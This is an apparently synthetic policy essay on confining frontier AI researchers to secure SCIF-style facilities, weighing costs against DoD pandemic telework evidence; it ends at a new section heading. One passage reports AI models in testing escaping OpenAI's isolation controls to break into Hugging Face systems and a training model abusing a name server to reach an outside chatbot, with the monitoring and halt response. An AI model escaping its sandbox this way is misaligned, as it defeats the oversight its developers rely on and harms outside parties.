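# On-site-only work in secure facilities: evidence from telework restrictions and the cost to AI developers

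## What on-site-only work in a secure facility is, and what has to be estimated

An on-site-only rule confines certain work to an approved facility and allows no access to it from home. US intelligence agencies, and many of the companies that work for them, have followed such a rule for decades because the most closely held intelligence may not leave specially built rooms. Writers on AI security now propose a similar rule for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable current models. The rule is meant to keep spies and thieves away from the models and the know-how behind them. Its effects on the companies are harder to see. Some researchers would want more pay or would leave. Some work would slow down, and some might improve because colleagues sit together. An epidemic that shut the building would stop the protected work. Estimating these effects requires evidence from people who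 already work this way, and from research on remote work, office mandates and pay among people who do not.

### The room, the clearance and the rule

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is an accredited room or building where people may handle sensitive compartmented information, the US government's term for classified material that concerns or derives from sensitive intelligence sources, methods or analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the policy. Its *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) allows agencies to process, store, use or discuss such information only in an accredited SCIF. The rule therefore bars employees from discussing the material by phone from home, as well as from working on it on a home computer.

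An agency's head accredits each of its SCIFs or delegates that power to one named Accrediting Official. All agencies build to the same physical and technical standard so that one agency can use a room that another has accredited. An agency head may waive parts of the standard for a documented mission need, but the official who grants waivers may not also be the Accrediting Official. A line manager therefore cannot let someone take the work home for a week. Only a few senior officials have accredited rooms in their homes.

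A clearance is a separate approval that applies to the person. Government investigators look into the applicant's background, and an agency then decides whether to trust the applicant with classified information. A cleared worker may be a government employee or work for a contractor, a company that an agency pays to do work for it. The work requires both a clearance and the room, so a cleared worker still has to do it there.

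The restriction applies to information, and most jobs include some work that does not need that information. *Moving to the Unclassified* (Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the research organization RAND, found that US law does not prohibit intelligence agencies from doing unclassified work outside SCIFs. It identified agency policy, technology and culture as the obstacles. *The US Intelligence Community's Complicated Relationship with Telework*, by Danoy, a former executive of the Defense Intelligence Agency, lists time sheets, benefits, training and first-pass analysis of publicly available material as work that could be moved out. Danoy was writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when agencies had few arrangements for doing such work elsewhere. They put staff on shifts to reduce the number of people in the buildings and assigned unclassified training courses to those at home,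 with what Danoy guesses were "mixed results".

On arrival at a secure facility, a worker passes armed guards and hands over their phone and belongings. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* also lists USB drives, cameras and fitness trackers among the items staff may not carry into some zones. The desk is typically in a windowless room (Danoy spent most of a career of more than 35 years in such "vaults"), and the computer has no connection to outside networks. Documents and the computer stay in the facility overnight, so a worker who has an idea on the way home has to wait until morning to work on it.

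### Why anyone proposes this for AI companies

Two assets are at stake, model weights and know-how. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Know-how is the training methods, code and design choices that make one company's models better or cheaper than another's. *Lock Down the Labs*, a June 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an early and explicit call for "all research personnel working from a SCIF". Aschenbrenner argued that foreign intelligence services would come to treat these assets as their first priority, while companies guarded them about as well as a technology start-up guards its customer software.

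The value of the know-how can be roughly estimated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs roughly eight times as much computing power for the same result, but could catch up within hours using stolen notes.

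Working from home is a security risk because the company does not control the home. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights describes the breach of the password manager LastPass. The attackers exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. A company can partly protect weights while people work from home by keeping the files on central servers and never on laptops. Know-how is harder to protect because it appears on the researcher's screen, in chat messages and in conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that any company could confine it completely. The case for a guarded workplace is in that respect stronger for research code and methods than for weights, but more people need the code and methods every day, so the rule would also be a greater burden.

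Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, each matched to a more capable adversary than the last. At level 4, meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state hackers, staff may access protected systems remotely only from a few approved, fixed office locations. At level 5, meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the strongest states, staff may not work remotely on the protected know-how at all. Buildings must meet the SCIF standard, staff need a clearance or an equivalent check, and some might have to live on or next to the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would probably require, but leave each company to decide whether its secrets warrant that protection.

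*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. It requires any system with network access to protected information to be in a "Red Zone", a space built on the SCIF model with interlocking entry doors, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Two authorized people must be present at all times, so a researcher who wants to stay late needs a colleague who will stay too. Unlike in government practice, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the space, and company vetting replaces a government clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough. Developers already face the threat that this vetting has to address. In a securities filing quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence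 to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic, one of the leading developers, expects continued attempts by people "seeking employment under false identities".

Government may also restrict access to a model for a limited period. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes an unpublished US framework under which reviewers would reportedly hold submitted models in high-security environments during a 30-day window, log access in detail and limit employees' access. This would affect who can use a finished model for a month, but would not determine where the developer's staff do their ordinary work.

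### Three rules that people confuse

"Working on site" can mean any of three arrangements, with different costs.

An office-attendance rule requires staff to come to an ordinary office on some or all days, but they can still work on a laptop at home in the evening. Return-to-office mandates at technology companies are rules of this kind. The President's January 2025 memorandum ordering agencies back to full-time in-person work was also such a rule for most federal employees.

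The estimate concerns an on-site-only rule, which allows protected work only inside the facility. Someone under this rule might work on site four days a week and do unprotected tasks at home on the fifth, but could not work on the protected code that day.

An air gap governs machines. The protected network has no connection to the internet or to any other outside network, wherever its users sit.

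The proposals treat on-site work and network isolation as separate measures. Aschenbrenner lists air-gapped data centers and SCIF work as two items. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce air-gapped production networks at level 4 and ban remote work at level 5. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the isolated network can extend over encrypted links to several sites, including an office in San Francisco, if each site meets the same standard. A researcher would then have to give up working from home but would not have to move to a remote data center, and that difference could be the largest factor in the estimate. A company could also require everyone to work in a guarded building while leaving its computers connected to the internet.

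Without this separation, an estimate for on-site-only work would include delays that other security measures cause. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves that hold model weights, and require all code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. That would slow research a good deal, even if the researchers already worked on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give another example, a researcher who needs to know how a colleague's training recipe depends on the choice of data. With no controls, the colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel. At level 5, the researcher does not know who works on the recipe. The request goes through an administrative office, two people write a sanitized summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on removable media. Most of that delay comes from restrictions on sharing information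 between teams, and little of it from the ban on working at home.

The same confusion affects the evidence. Studies of return-to-office mandates measure a milder restriction than having to work in a SCIF. Cleared workers face the secure site, the isolated network and the clearance process together, so their complaints may overstate the burden of on-site work by itself. They also chose the job knowing its terms, so AI researchers hired under looser terms could react more strongly.

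### The quantities an estimate needs

The relevant cost is the marginal cost that a rule adds to the company's existing practice. An engineer who already comes in five days a week and never logs in from home would lose no days of working from home under any rule. The table lists the quantities to estimate and the state of the evidence on each.

| Quantity | What has to be found | State of the evidence |
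|---|---|---|
| People affected | Staff whose work touches protected weights, code or methods | A company can count them once it decides what to protect |
| Days at home lost | Days a week these people now do protected work at home | A company can count them from its own records |
| Extra pay | The raise that would make the job as attractive as before | Economists have measured what civilian workers would give up for remote work |
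| Extra departures and replacement cost | The rise in attrition (the share of staff who leave in a year) and the cost of each replacement | Researchers have measured departures after office mandates; for defense work there are mainly officials' accounts |
| Change in output | Work done on site compared with work done partly at home | Measured in some civilian jobs; judged by officials in defense |
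| Time lost to site rules | Time spent on entry, lockers, escorts and missing devices | Largely testimony and assumption |
| Cost of a site closure | Pay and delay while nobody can enter | Agencies have records of what they paid contractors in the pandemic; the lost work is harder to value |
| Security gained | The fall in the chance of theft, and the harm avoided | Expert judgment and past cases |

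Several of these overlap. A company that raises pay enough to keep everyone content should see few extra departures, so an estimate that includes both the full raise and the full rise in attrition counts part of the loss twice.

Defense workers are otherwise the closest match, but the evidence on them relies most on judgment rather than measurement. *Civilian Telework and Remote Work*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports Defense Department officials as saying that telework, in which staff work elsewhere but still report regularly to an office, lowered the morale and retention of colleagues who were ineligible for it. Those colleagues are in much the position an on-site-only rule would create. The officials also said that telework had maintained or improved productivity while reducing collaboration. However, the department had no clear requirement to evaluate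 its programs formally, and GAO concluded that without one it could not tell whether they helped recruitment and retention. The officials' statements are reasonable evidence that an effect exists and of its direction, but not of its size.

The proposals mostly give placeholder figures for output inside a SCIF. In *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish recommend SCIFs for outside auditors of AI models. They ask in a footnote whether productivity there would fall by 20 percent, by a factor of 2 or by a factor of 10, and leave the question to later work. A team of 100 would lose the output of 20, 50 or 90 people, respectively. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumes for the sake of argument that all security measures combined would slow research by 10 percent. He argues that the country should accept this, because research at 90 percent speed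 with its secrets intact is better than a lead that rivals can steal at once. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

Confusing a percent increase with a percentage-point increase can distort the result more than any of these disputes. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has annual attrition of 10 percent, so 100 people leave in a normal year, and a study finds that a stricter rule raises attrition by 14 percent. The new rate is 11.4 percent, or 114 departures. If attrition instead rose by 14 percentage points, the rate would be 24 percent, or 240 departures. The company would then have 140 extra people to replace rather than 14, at ten times the cost.

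## How frontier AI companies work today and what a secure-site rule would change

OpenAI and Anthropic hire for hybrid work, with the week split between home and office, so an on-site-only rule would change some ordinary weekdays for their staff. The change at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is harder to judge from outside. Employees at all five companies have described working far longer than an office day, and how much the rule would harm the companies may depend more on this late-night and Sunday work than on how many days staff attend.

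### Required days

OpenAI's research jobs require three office days a week. This schedule applies to the *Research Program Manager*, a San Francisco job posted in late November 2026 that involves working directly with experimental results and research workflows, the kind of know-how a secure-site rule would protect. Job-board listings from May 2026 for *Researcher, Training* and *Researcher, Alignment* show the same schedule, so it also covers people who design new model architectures. There are exceptions, such as a five-day job advertised in June 2026 for a workplace business partner, who has to be on site to help run the offices.

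Anthropic's general rule is looser. In January 2026 it expected all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25 percent of the time, and warned that some roles might need more. That is about five working days a month, which on its face would let someone live in another city and fly in for one week in four. For one job that month that involved working closely with sales teams, Anthropic wanted people in San Francisco at least two days a week, with some leeway for applicants who had not yet moved. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) is labelled "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)" next to San Francisco, New York and Washington, but also gives its location type as "On-Site", so job-board labels are a poor guide to where people work.

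There is less public evidence on the other three companies, Google, Meta and xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin recommended that employees working on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, come to the office at least every weekday, and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity. This was advice, not a rule, and it is nearly two years old. Reporting on Meta and xAI deals mostly with hours and working conditions. An estimate for any of the three would have to start from that company's own door and login records.

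### Reported hours

In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TweakTown's summary of the interviews, *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks*, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and some people worked more than 90 hours a week during release periods. These periods could last for weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Many outlets repeated the figures, but they all come from one set of interviews, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk.

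Other evidence also points to long hours but doesn't measure them well. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, described weeks of 80 hours or more, including weekends, as becoming the norm at AI start-ups. Asia Business Daily cites company-card data from the payments firm Ramp showing that Saturday afternoon purchases in San Francisco rose significantly between January and August 2025 compared with a year earlier. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post*, reported that an xAI engineer posted at 5:30 one morning about having just closed a laptop after 19 hours of work. The post described the engineer's longest day there so far, so it doesn't show how long a normal day is.

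The burden of a secure-site rule depends more on where employees work than on their total hours. 凤凰网's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026), a Chinese account of the BBC interviews, reports that the former OpenAI employee went to the office on Saturdays or Sundays, either to catch up or to check that systems were still working. A secure-site rule would not affect those hours if the facility opened at weekends, but it would prevent employees from working on protected code at home in the evening. None of these accounts separates hours worked in the office from hours worked at home, although a company could easily do so from its own records.

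### Work that does not wait for the morning

A large training run can last for weeks, and somebody has to notice when it fails. Staff who can log in from home can check a graph before bed, restart a crashed job, or stop an experiment that is wasting computing power. Under an on-site-only rule, nobody could do this until someone reached the building. Suppose a job on 10,000 chips crashes at 11 p.m. and nobody can restart it until 9 a.m. If the company values a chip at $2 an hour, the delay costs $200,000, unless software restarts the job or another job uses the chips. Restarting the job from home might have taken five minutes, so counting only lost staff hours would miss most of the loss.

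On-call duty has become more demanding because developers now have to watch what their models do during training. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

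Two recent incidents at OpenAI happened on weekends, both described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In July, models being tested got around OpenAI's isolation controls through an internal service for downloading software components, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The internal service failed on July 4, a Saturday and a public holiday, and the security response began the next day. On September 20, a Sunday, a model in training exploited a badly configured name server to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours.

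To respond in three minutes on a Sunday, a company needs someone who is already on site or can examine the evidence remotely. Without remote access, it would have to staff the site around the clock. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. One post for each of the three teams that OpenAI alerts would take about 13 people. They could do ordinary work between alarms, so their salaries would not all be an extra cost, but few researchers take a job expecting night shifts.

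The company could reduce this burden by separating permission to stop a job from permission to inspect it. OpenAI already has a central "Control Room" that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. An on-call engineer could in principle stop a job from home without seeing any protected code. False alarms would delay work, though, because a job paused as a precaution at midnight would stay paused until someone on site could inspect it.

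AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also increase the amount of work lost when staff are away. According to figures relayed in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI's coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Agents inside a secure site could keep working overnight, but if one got stuck at 8 p.m., or finished and needed a decision about the next experiment, nobody could respond from home.

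### Why full attendance does not make the rule cheap

The marginal cost of an on-site-only rule depends on what each researcher loses, which can vary a lot. Suppose a hybrid researcher works ten hours a day, three days in the office and two at home, and doesn't work in the evenings. If all of the work is protected, the rule takes away both home days, but the researcher could still work the same 50 hours by coming in five days a week. The researcher would lose time to extra commuting and the freedom to work at home, and the company might have to make up for both in pay.

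A colleague might already work 50 hours in the office from Monday to Friday and another 20 at home in the evenings and at weekends. The rule would not change this researcher's office days, but it would remove 20 of 70 working hours, or 29 percent, unless the researcher went back to the facility at night. If half of the home hours go to messages and published papers that need no protection, the loss falls to 10 hours, or 14 percent.

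An attendance survey would record the colleague's loss as zero, so it would understate the loss most at companies where people come in every day and carry on working at home. That is roughly the pattern Brin recommended if staff do some of the 60 hours outside the office. Hours at the end of a 70-hour week are probably less productive than the rest, and some people would move the work into the office day, so 29 percent is an upper limit on lost output in this example. A month-long trial in which one team gave up remote access could settle how much of the work would move, which company-card and interview evidence cannot.

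### Other cities, other countries

Someone who works far from the secure site would have to move, change to unprotected work or leave. This could include Anthropic employees who live far from the office and come in one week a month under its 25 percent policy. OpenAI already offers relocation assistance to new research program managers, but those hires have chosen to move. It is harder to persuade an established researcher whose family has not made that choice.

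The alternative is a secure site in each city. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and many staff in California, so a single site would split its researchers into those with access and those without. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would allow encrypted links between sites, but each site would still need its own guards, building work and accreditation, and the cost per person rises quickly when an office has only a few researchers. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present, which would be harder for an office of four than for one of 400. If one of the four were on holiday and another were ill, neither of the remaining two could work unless the other came in.

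The rule would also limit work during travel, though this would be a smaller loss. A researcher at a conference, or visiting an office without a secure room, could answer ordinary email but could not look at protected results. People whose jobs require frequent travel would lose more of the week, although many of them, such as policy staff, may need little protected material.

### What companies already isolate

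OpenAI has done much to isolate its training systems, mainly to keep its models from escaping. After the July break-in, it paused model activity in research clusters that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of job before letting it resume. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it estimated that monitoring needs roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

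OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the offline environments that replaced the old arrangement. Models in training now use a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the company's safeguards for each stage from research to public release. Frontier training runs behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster.

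A cluster isolated in this way can still accept logins from approved staff through a controlled gateway, and OpenAI's research job postings from the same month offer two days a week away from the office. The isolation covers only the research stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that before a new model's public release, employees use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A rule to protect know-how would have to cover those everyday tools as well as the training cluster.

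OpenAI has already gone through the delays of 2026, so they would not count toward the added burden of keeping its researchers on site. If a government later required both an isolated network and on-site work, OpenAI would have less left to build than a developer that still trained its models with live internet access. Both would still have to close remote access for staff.

None of the five companies appears to have announced a site-only rule for its own staff. The nearest arrangement is in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026), whose protocols include a secure, on-site environment for outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that study or test AI models. Visitors on a defined project are much easier to confine than several thousand employees, and their experience would show little about whether staff would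 accept the same terms permanently.

### Headcount and pay

Job-board listings for OpenAI (May 2026) and Anthropic (*People Program Manager*, December 29, 2025) put each company at 5,001 to 10,000 employees. The top of that range is twice the bottom, so an estimate would require each company's own count. Meta is far larger. It cut some 8,000 jobs, or 10 percent of its workforce, in spring 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). These figures imply about 80,000 employees before the cut and 72,000 after it. Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026) reported that the unit had 6,500 people in June. A site rule might cover fewer people than that, because Meta had assigned some of the unit's engineers to label data, which may not require access to model weights or training methods.

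The advertised salaries below leave out equity, which both companies offer on top.

| Company and role | Date | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training researcher | May 2026 | $360,000–$440,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | May 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, research program manager | November 2026 | $239,000–$328,000 |
| Anthropic, role working with sales teams | January 2026 | $320,000–$400,000 |
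| Anthropic, role involving products with many users | January 2026 | $290,000–$365,000 |
| Anthropic, people program manager | December 2025 | $245,000–$310,000 |

The Anthropic jobs are not research posts, so their pay is a weaker guide to what Anthropic's researchers earn. If OpenAI raised salaries to compensate for a site rule, each 1 percent increase would cost $4,000 a year for a training researcher at the $400,000 midpoint, and more if the company raised equity in proportion.

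## Deciding which work must stay on site: the Pentagon's pandemic telework system

Only people whose work has to stay in the building would get a raise to compensate for a secure-site rule, and many of them could still do some of their tasks elsewhere. A company therefore has to decide which tasks must stay on site before it can estimate what the rule would cost. The US Defense Department had to make this decision within weeks in March 2020, when it sent most of its office staff home and had to determine what information they could use there.

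### Who went home and who stayed

Most Defense Department office staff could telework during the pandemic. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, surveyed military and civilian personnel in August 2020. The resulting report, *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (2021), found that 88.2 percent of respondents had teleworked at least part of the time since mid-March, and 55.8 percent full-time. About two-thirds had teleworked at least occasionally before the pandemic, but only 6.2 percent full-time.

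The 88.2 percent figure covers only survey respondents, who were not typical of the department. The inspector general invited 269,282 people to take the survey, and 56,057 (20.8 percent) responded. Civilians sent 87 percent of the responses but made up 26 percent of the 2.66 million people from whom the sample was drawn. Service members were less likely to telework, at about 74 percent. Weighting the two groups by their share of that population lowers the overall figure to about 78 percent.

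Even that figure leaves out the workers who most resemble those under an on-site-only rule. The inspector general excluded staff of the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other intelligence agencies to keep sensitive data out of the survey. Only 2.4 percent of respondents worked in intelligence and combat support, while 16 percent worked in accounting, auditing and budgeting. The Air Force's technology development and acquisition staff may be a closer match to an AI developer's staff. An Air Force official told FlightGlobal that about 93 percent of them were working remotely in April 2020, though that group includes people who buy technology as well as people who develop it.

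About 6,400 respondents did not telework. Half of them said their work could not be done remotely, including some police officers, mechanics and medical staff, who have to be physically present whether or not their work involves classified information. Another quarter said they were not eligible, which may reflect an employer's decision more than the nature of the work. One respondent's job description ruled out telework, even though the respondent estimated that about 80 percent of the job could be done remotely with equipment already issued.

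The answers about individual tasks are more useful for an estimate. Of the teleworkers who answered the question, 6,694 (about 15 percent) needed classified information for a significant portion or key aspect of their work, and only 848 of those could access it from outside the office. The rest still teleworked some of the time, so even jobs that depended on classified material included tasks people could do at home. A company that counted every such job as wholly on-site would overstate the cost of the rule.

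About 19 percent of teleworkers had tasks they could not complete from home, and 57 percent of those who rated these tasks called them important or very important. More people cited documents or other resources left at the workplace (4,663) than classified information (3,420). A company could solve much of the problem of left-behind resources by scanning files or moving them to another system, but the limits on classified information would remain for as long as the security rule did.

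### What staff could use at home

Before the pandemic, the department had built its networks assuming that almost everyone would work inside government buildings, and many of its remote connections could not handle the number of teleworkers. At the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' work, only 4,000 of 9,200 teleworkers could connect at first. About 132,000 people in the Navy had no laptops and needed to take their office desktops home to have full access.

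The department's emergency telework system was Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR), a version of Microsoft Teams in a commercial cloud. It launched in March 2020 and had 2.3 million users at its peak, according to Federal News Network. Because CVR ran outside the department's network, staff could hold meetings, chat and share files without using the overloaded connections. They could also log in from their own computers and phones.

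The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "impact level", according to how sensitive the data in them may be. CVR operated at Impact Level 2, which is for information that is neither classified nor controlled, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Commercial Virtual Remote Environment Officially Sunsets* (2021). Controlled unclassified information would normally need a more secure system. This is material, such as some technical and personal data, that is not secret but that a law or policy requires agencies to protect.

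The department relaxed this limit in a memo of March 26, 2020, which temporarily allowed certain basic controlled information into the Level 2 cloud. The U.S. Navy's *DOD Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR) Collaboration Environment* (2020) listed what remained off limits for sailors and civilian staff: controlled technical information, details of naval nuclear propulsion, law enforcement data, and all but the least sensitive personal data. Classified work was forbidden. The Naval Postgraduate School's *COVID FAQS Commercial Virtual Remote Environment* prohibited users from downloading anything from CVR to a personal device.

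The harm that disclosure could do therefore determined which tasks had to stay on site, and many jobs could be done only partly from home. An engineer could use CVR at home to discuss a project's schedule but not to share its controlled technical drawings. The department also accepted more risk than usual because many people would otherwise have had little to do.

That exception lasted longer than planned. The department first authorized CVR until September 2020, then extended it to December and again to June 2021, and shut it down on June 15. The U.S. Marine Corps (2021) told Marines that files would not be transferred in bulk, so they would have to move any they wanted to keep. The U.S. Navy reminded staff in *End of Life (EOL) of Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR) Teams* (2021) that controlled information was once again barred from personal devices.

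CVR's permanent replacements run on Microsoft 365 and can hold data up to Impact Level 5, which covers the most sensitive unclassified information. Each military service runs its own version, according to the Department of Defense's cloud site. Federal News Network reported that 80 percent of the workforce had moved to the new systems by the time CVR closed. With these systems, the department could let staff work remotely on material that CVR had excluded.

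Remote access to classified information grew far more slowly than unclassified remote work. Federal News Network's *DoD, IC juggling telework, workforce flexibilities to accomplish classified work* quotes an official who said the department moved into unclassified remote work "very broadly over the span of 60 days", but took much longer to meet demand at the secret level. The department began with roughly a dozen scattered programs, and the NSA had to approve the arrangements. The Air Force's deviceONE laptops were meant to reach even top-secret data from an unclassified setting, according to Breaking Defense's *New Air Force deviceONE To Allow Remote Top-Secret Access For Services, IC* (2020). But in the August survey, 1,300 respondents were still waiting for a device that could reach classified networks from home, and only 166 had received one since the move to telework.

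### When people went around the rules

About 15 percent of teleworkers who answered the question had used software or other tools that their part of the department had not provided, most often commercial video services such as Zoom. The inspector general blamed poor preparation, but missing tools explain only part of this, since 65 percent of the people who used an outside video service also said they had been given every application they needed. The most common reasons for using outside tools were that the official computers or networks were too slow and that the outside tools made collaboration easier.

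The department allowed people to use personal computers for CVR, and 17,461 respondents said they used personal equipment because they had not been issued any equipment. The department expressly prohibited printing official work on personal printers, but 9,666 people did so. A separate audit by the DoD Inspector General (2021) found that components applied the required network protections inconsistently.

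Staff at an AI company that allowed some work at home would face the same temptation. A researcher who is allowed to draft a public paper at home, but must wait two days to get a harmless chart out of the secure site, might redraw the chart from memory or describe the unpublished experiment to a colleague in an ordinary chat. To keep staff from routinely bypassing the split between home and site, the company would have to budget for fast, usable tools outside the secure site and for people to review the material that moves between the two.

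### How productive people thought they were

The inspector general also asked teleworkers how their productivity compared with before the pandemic. Of the 45,521 who answered, 47.0 percent said it had risen, 41.1 percent said it had stayed the same and 11.9 percent said it had fallen. Among those who reported a rise and left a comment, 78.8 percent credited fewer interruptions and distractions. Even among people who had network problems in the first two weeks, 84.3 percent reported the same or higher productivity.

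These are people's judgments of their own work, and many had a reason to be generous, since more than 37,000 respondents wanted regular telework to continue. The inspector general suspected the opposite bias, because people with computer problems may have been more likely to reply, but could not measure either effect. Some supervisors disagreed with the favorable judgments. One wrote that telework had helped people who work independently but lowered the output of those who need a lot of oversight.

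The survey question also did not measure how much productivity had changed. If the 47 percent who improved each produced 5 percent more, and the 12 percent who declined each produced 30 percent less, total output would have fallen by about 1 percent. Longer hours could also raise output without any gain per hour. One respondent was willing to work more than 50 hours a week because telework had saved 20 to 25 hours of commuting. The survey is fair evidence that a large office workforce could continue its work from home, but it cannot be used to estimate the percentage of output that an AI company would lose by bringing people back.

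### Agencies built around the secure room

At the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, telework barely existed before the pandemic. In 2023 Kristina Walter, who led the agency's workforce initiative, put it at 4 percent, Federal News Network reported. Walter didn't say whether this meant 4 percent of staff, hours or jobs, so the figure can't be compared exactly with the 88.2 percent, but the gap is too large for differing definitions alone to explain.

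Secrecy was much of the reason NSA employees had to work on site, but the way the agency had arranged its work also contributed. Most employees worked on classified networks, and Walter said the agency lacked "a critical mass of people" on the unclassified side, so anyone who moved there would have few colleagues to work with. Yet Walter thought that contracting, training, recruitment and even some software development, cybersecurity analysis and research could be unclassified to some extent.

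The NSA had started a pilot that paid new hires to work on unclassified problems while they waited for a clearance. An AI company with a slow vetting process could similarly have new researchers work on public benchmarks or openly available models. The agency was also considering giving staff desks at other intelligence sites closer to their homes, which would shorten their commutes while keeping the on-site rule.

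Proposals for a larger shift predate the pandemic. In 2018 Weinbaum and colleagues studied seven federal agencies whose staff worked outside government facilities, and interviewed people at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps. They recommended moving suitable work onto unclassified systems and writing clear guides to what counts as controlled information, so that employees would not have to guess. They warned that the change might not save money. An agency might need fewer clearances and lose fewer staff, but it would have to pay for remote log-ins and ways to transfer files between systems.

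After the first months of the pandemic, *Intelligence After Next* (Linnebur, Callsen and colleagues, 2020) made a broader case for telework. The paper, written for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, proposed telework pilots in human resources, finance and research, and moving large parts of open-source and geospatial intelligence to unclassified networks. Smaller teams in SCIFs would then combine the results with secret sources. One obstacle was that agencies had mixed classified and unclassified material on classified systems, so someone would first have to separate the two.

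Their most useful example is the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites and whose core work is highly classified. In May 2020 its director told supervisors to develop unclassified projects for every employee, amounting to 20 percent of the work schedule, or one day a week. Linnebur and colleagues give no results, so it is unclear how many supervisors managed this or how valuable the projects were. A supervisor ordered to find a day of unclassified work can always find some, but it may not be work the agency would otherwise have chosen.

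Policy can also keep work on site that could safely be done elsewhere. GAO found that from late 2021 to early 2025, the Defense Department classed 65 to 68 percent of its civilian positions as suitable for telework or remote work, yet civilians did 81 percent of their 2024 hours in person. By July 2025, after the President's order, about 92 percent of civilian employees had returned to full-time in-person work.

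### Sorting the work of an AI company

The Pentagon's test is what a thief could learn by taking over the home computer on which someone does a task. This test carries over fairly directly to AI developers, and the table applies it to their typical work. Each company would have to adjust the answers to fit its own systems and the secrets it has decided to protect.

| Work | What a thief could learn | Reasonable location |
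|---|---|---|
| Recruiting, finance, most legal work | Personal and commercial data | Home, on a company-managed computer |
| Sales, communications, public policy | Plans for unreleased products | Home, with some briefings on site |
| Engineering for released products | Product code and customer data | Home, if the code is separate from training code |
| Testing a model through its ordinary interface | The model's answers and weaknesses | Home for released models; on site for unreleased ones |
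| Research on training methods | Code, recipes and experimental results | On site |
| Running systems that store model weights | The weights, or a way to reach them | On site |
| Reading published papers, drafting public ones | Little, if drafts contain no protected results | Home |

Job titles are a poor guide to which work must stay on site. A research program manager may write no code but see the results of a dozen projects, so that person's screen could be more valuable to a spy than an engineer's. A lawyer would have to be on site to review a patent application on a training method but could do most other tasks at home.

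An internal AI assistant with access to source code and messages can also undo the sorting of jobs into on-site and remote, because an accountant working from home could use it to see a researcher's secrets. The company would have to restrict what the assistant can retrieve for remote users, or treat every job that uses it as protected.

Applying the test to individual tasks can considerably reduce the number of home days lost. If 300 researchers each work at home two days a week and the company treats all their work as protected, they lose 600 home days a week in total. If a fifth of their work is unprotected, as the National Reconnaissance Office tried to arrange, and they can do it all on one day, they lose 300.

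## Paying people who cannot reach the site: Section 3610 and cleared contractors

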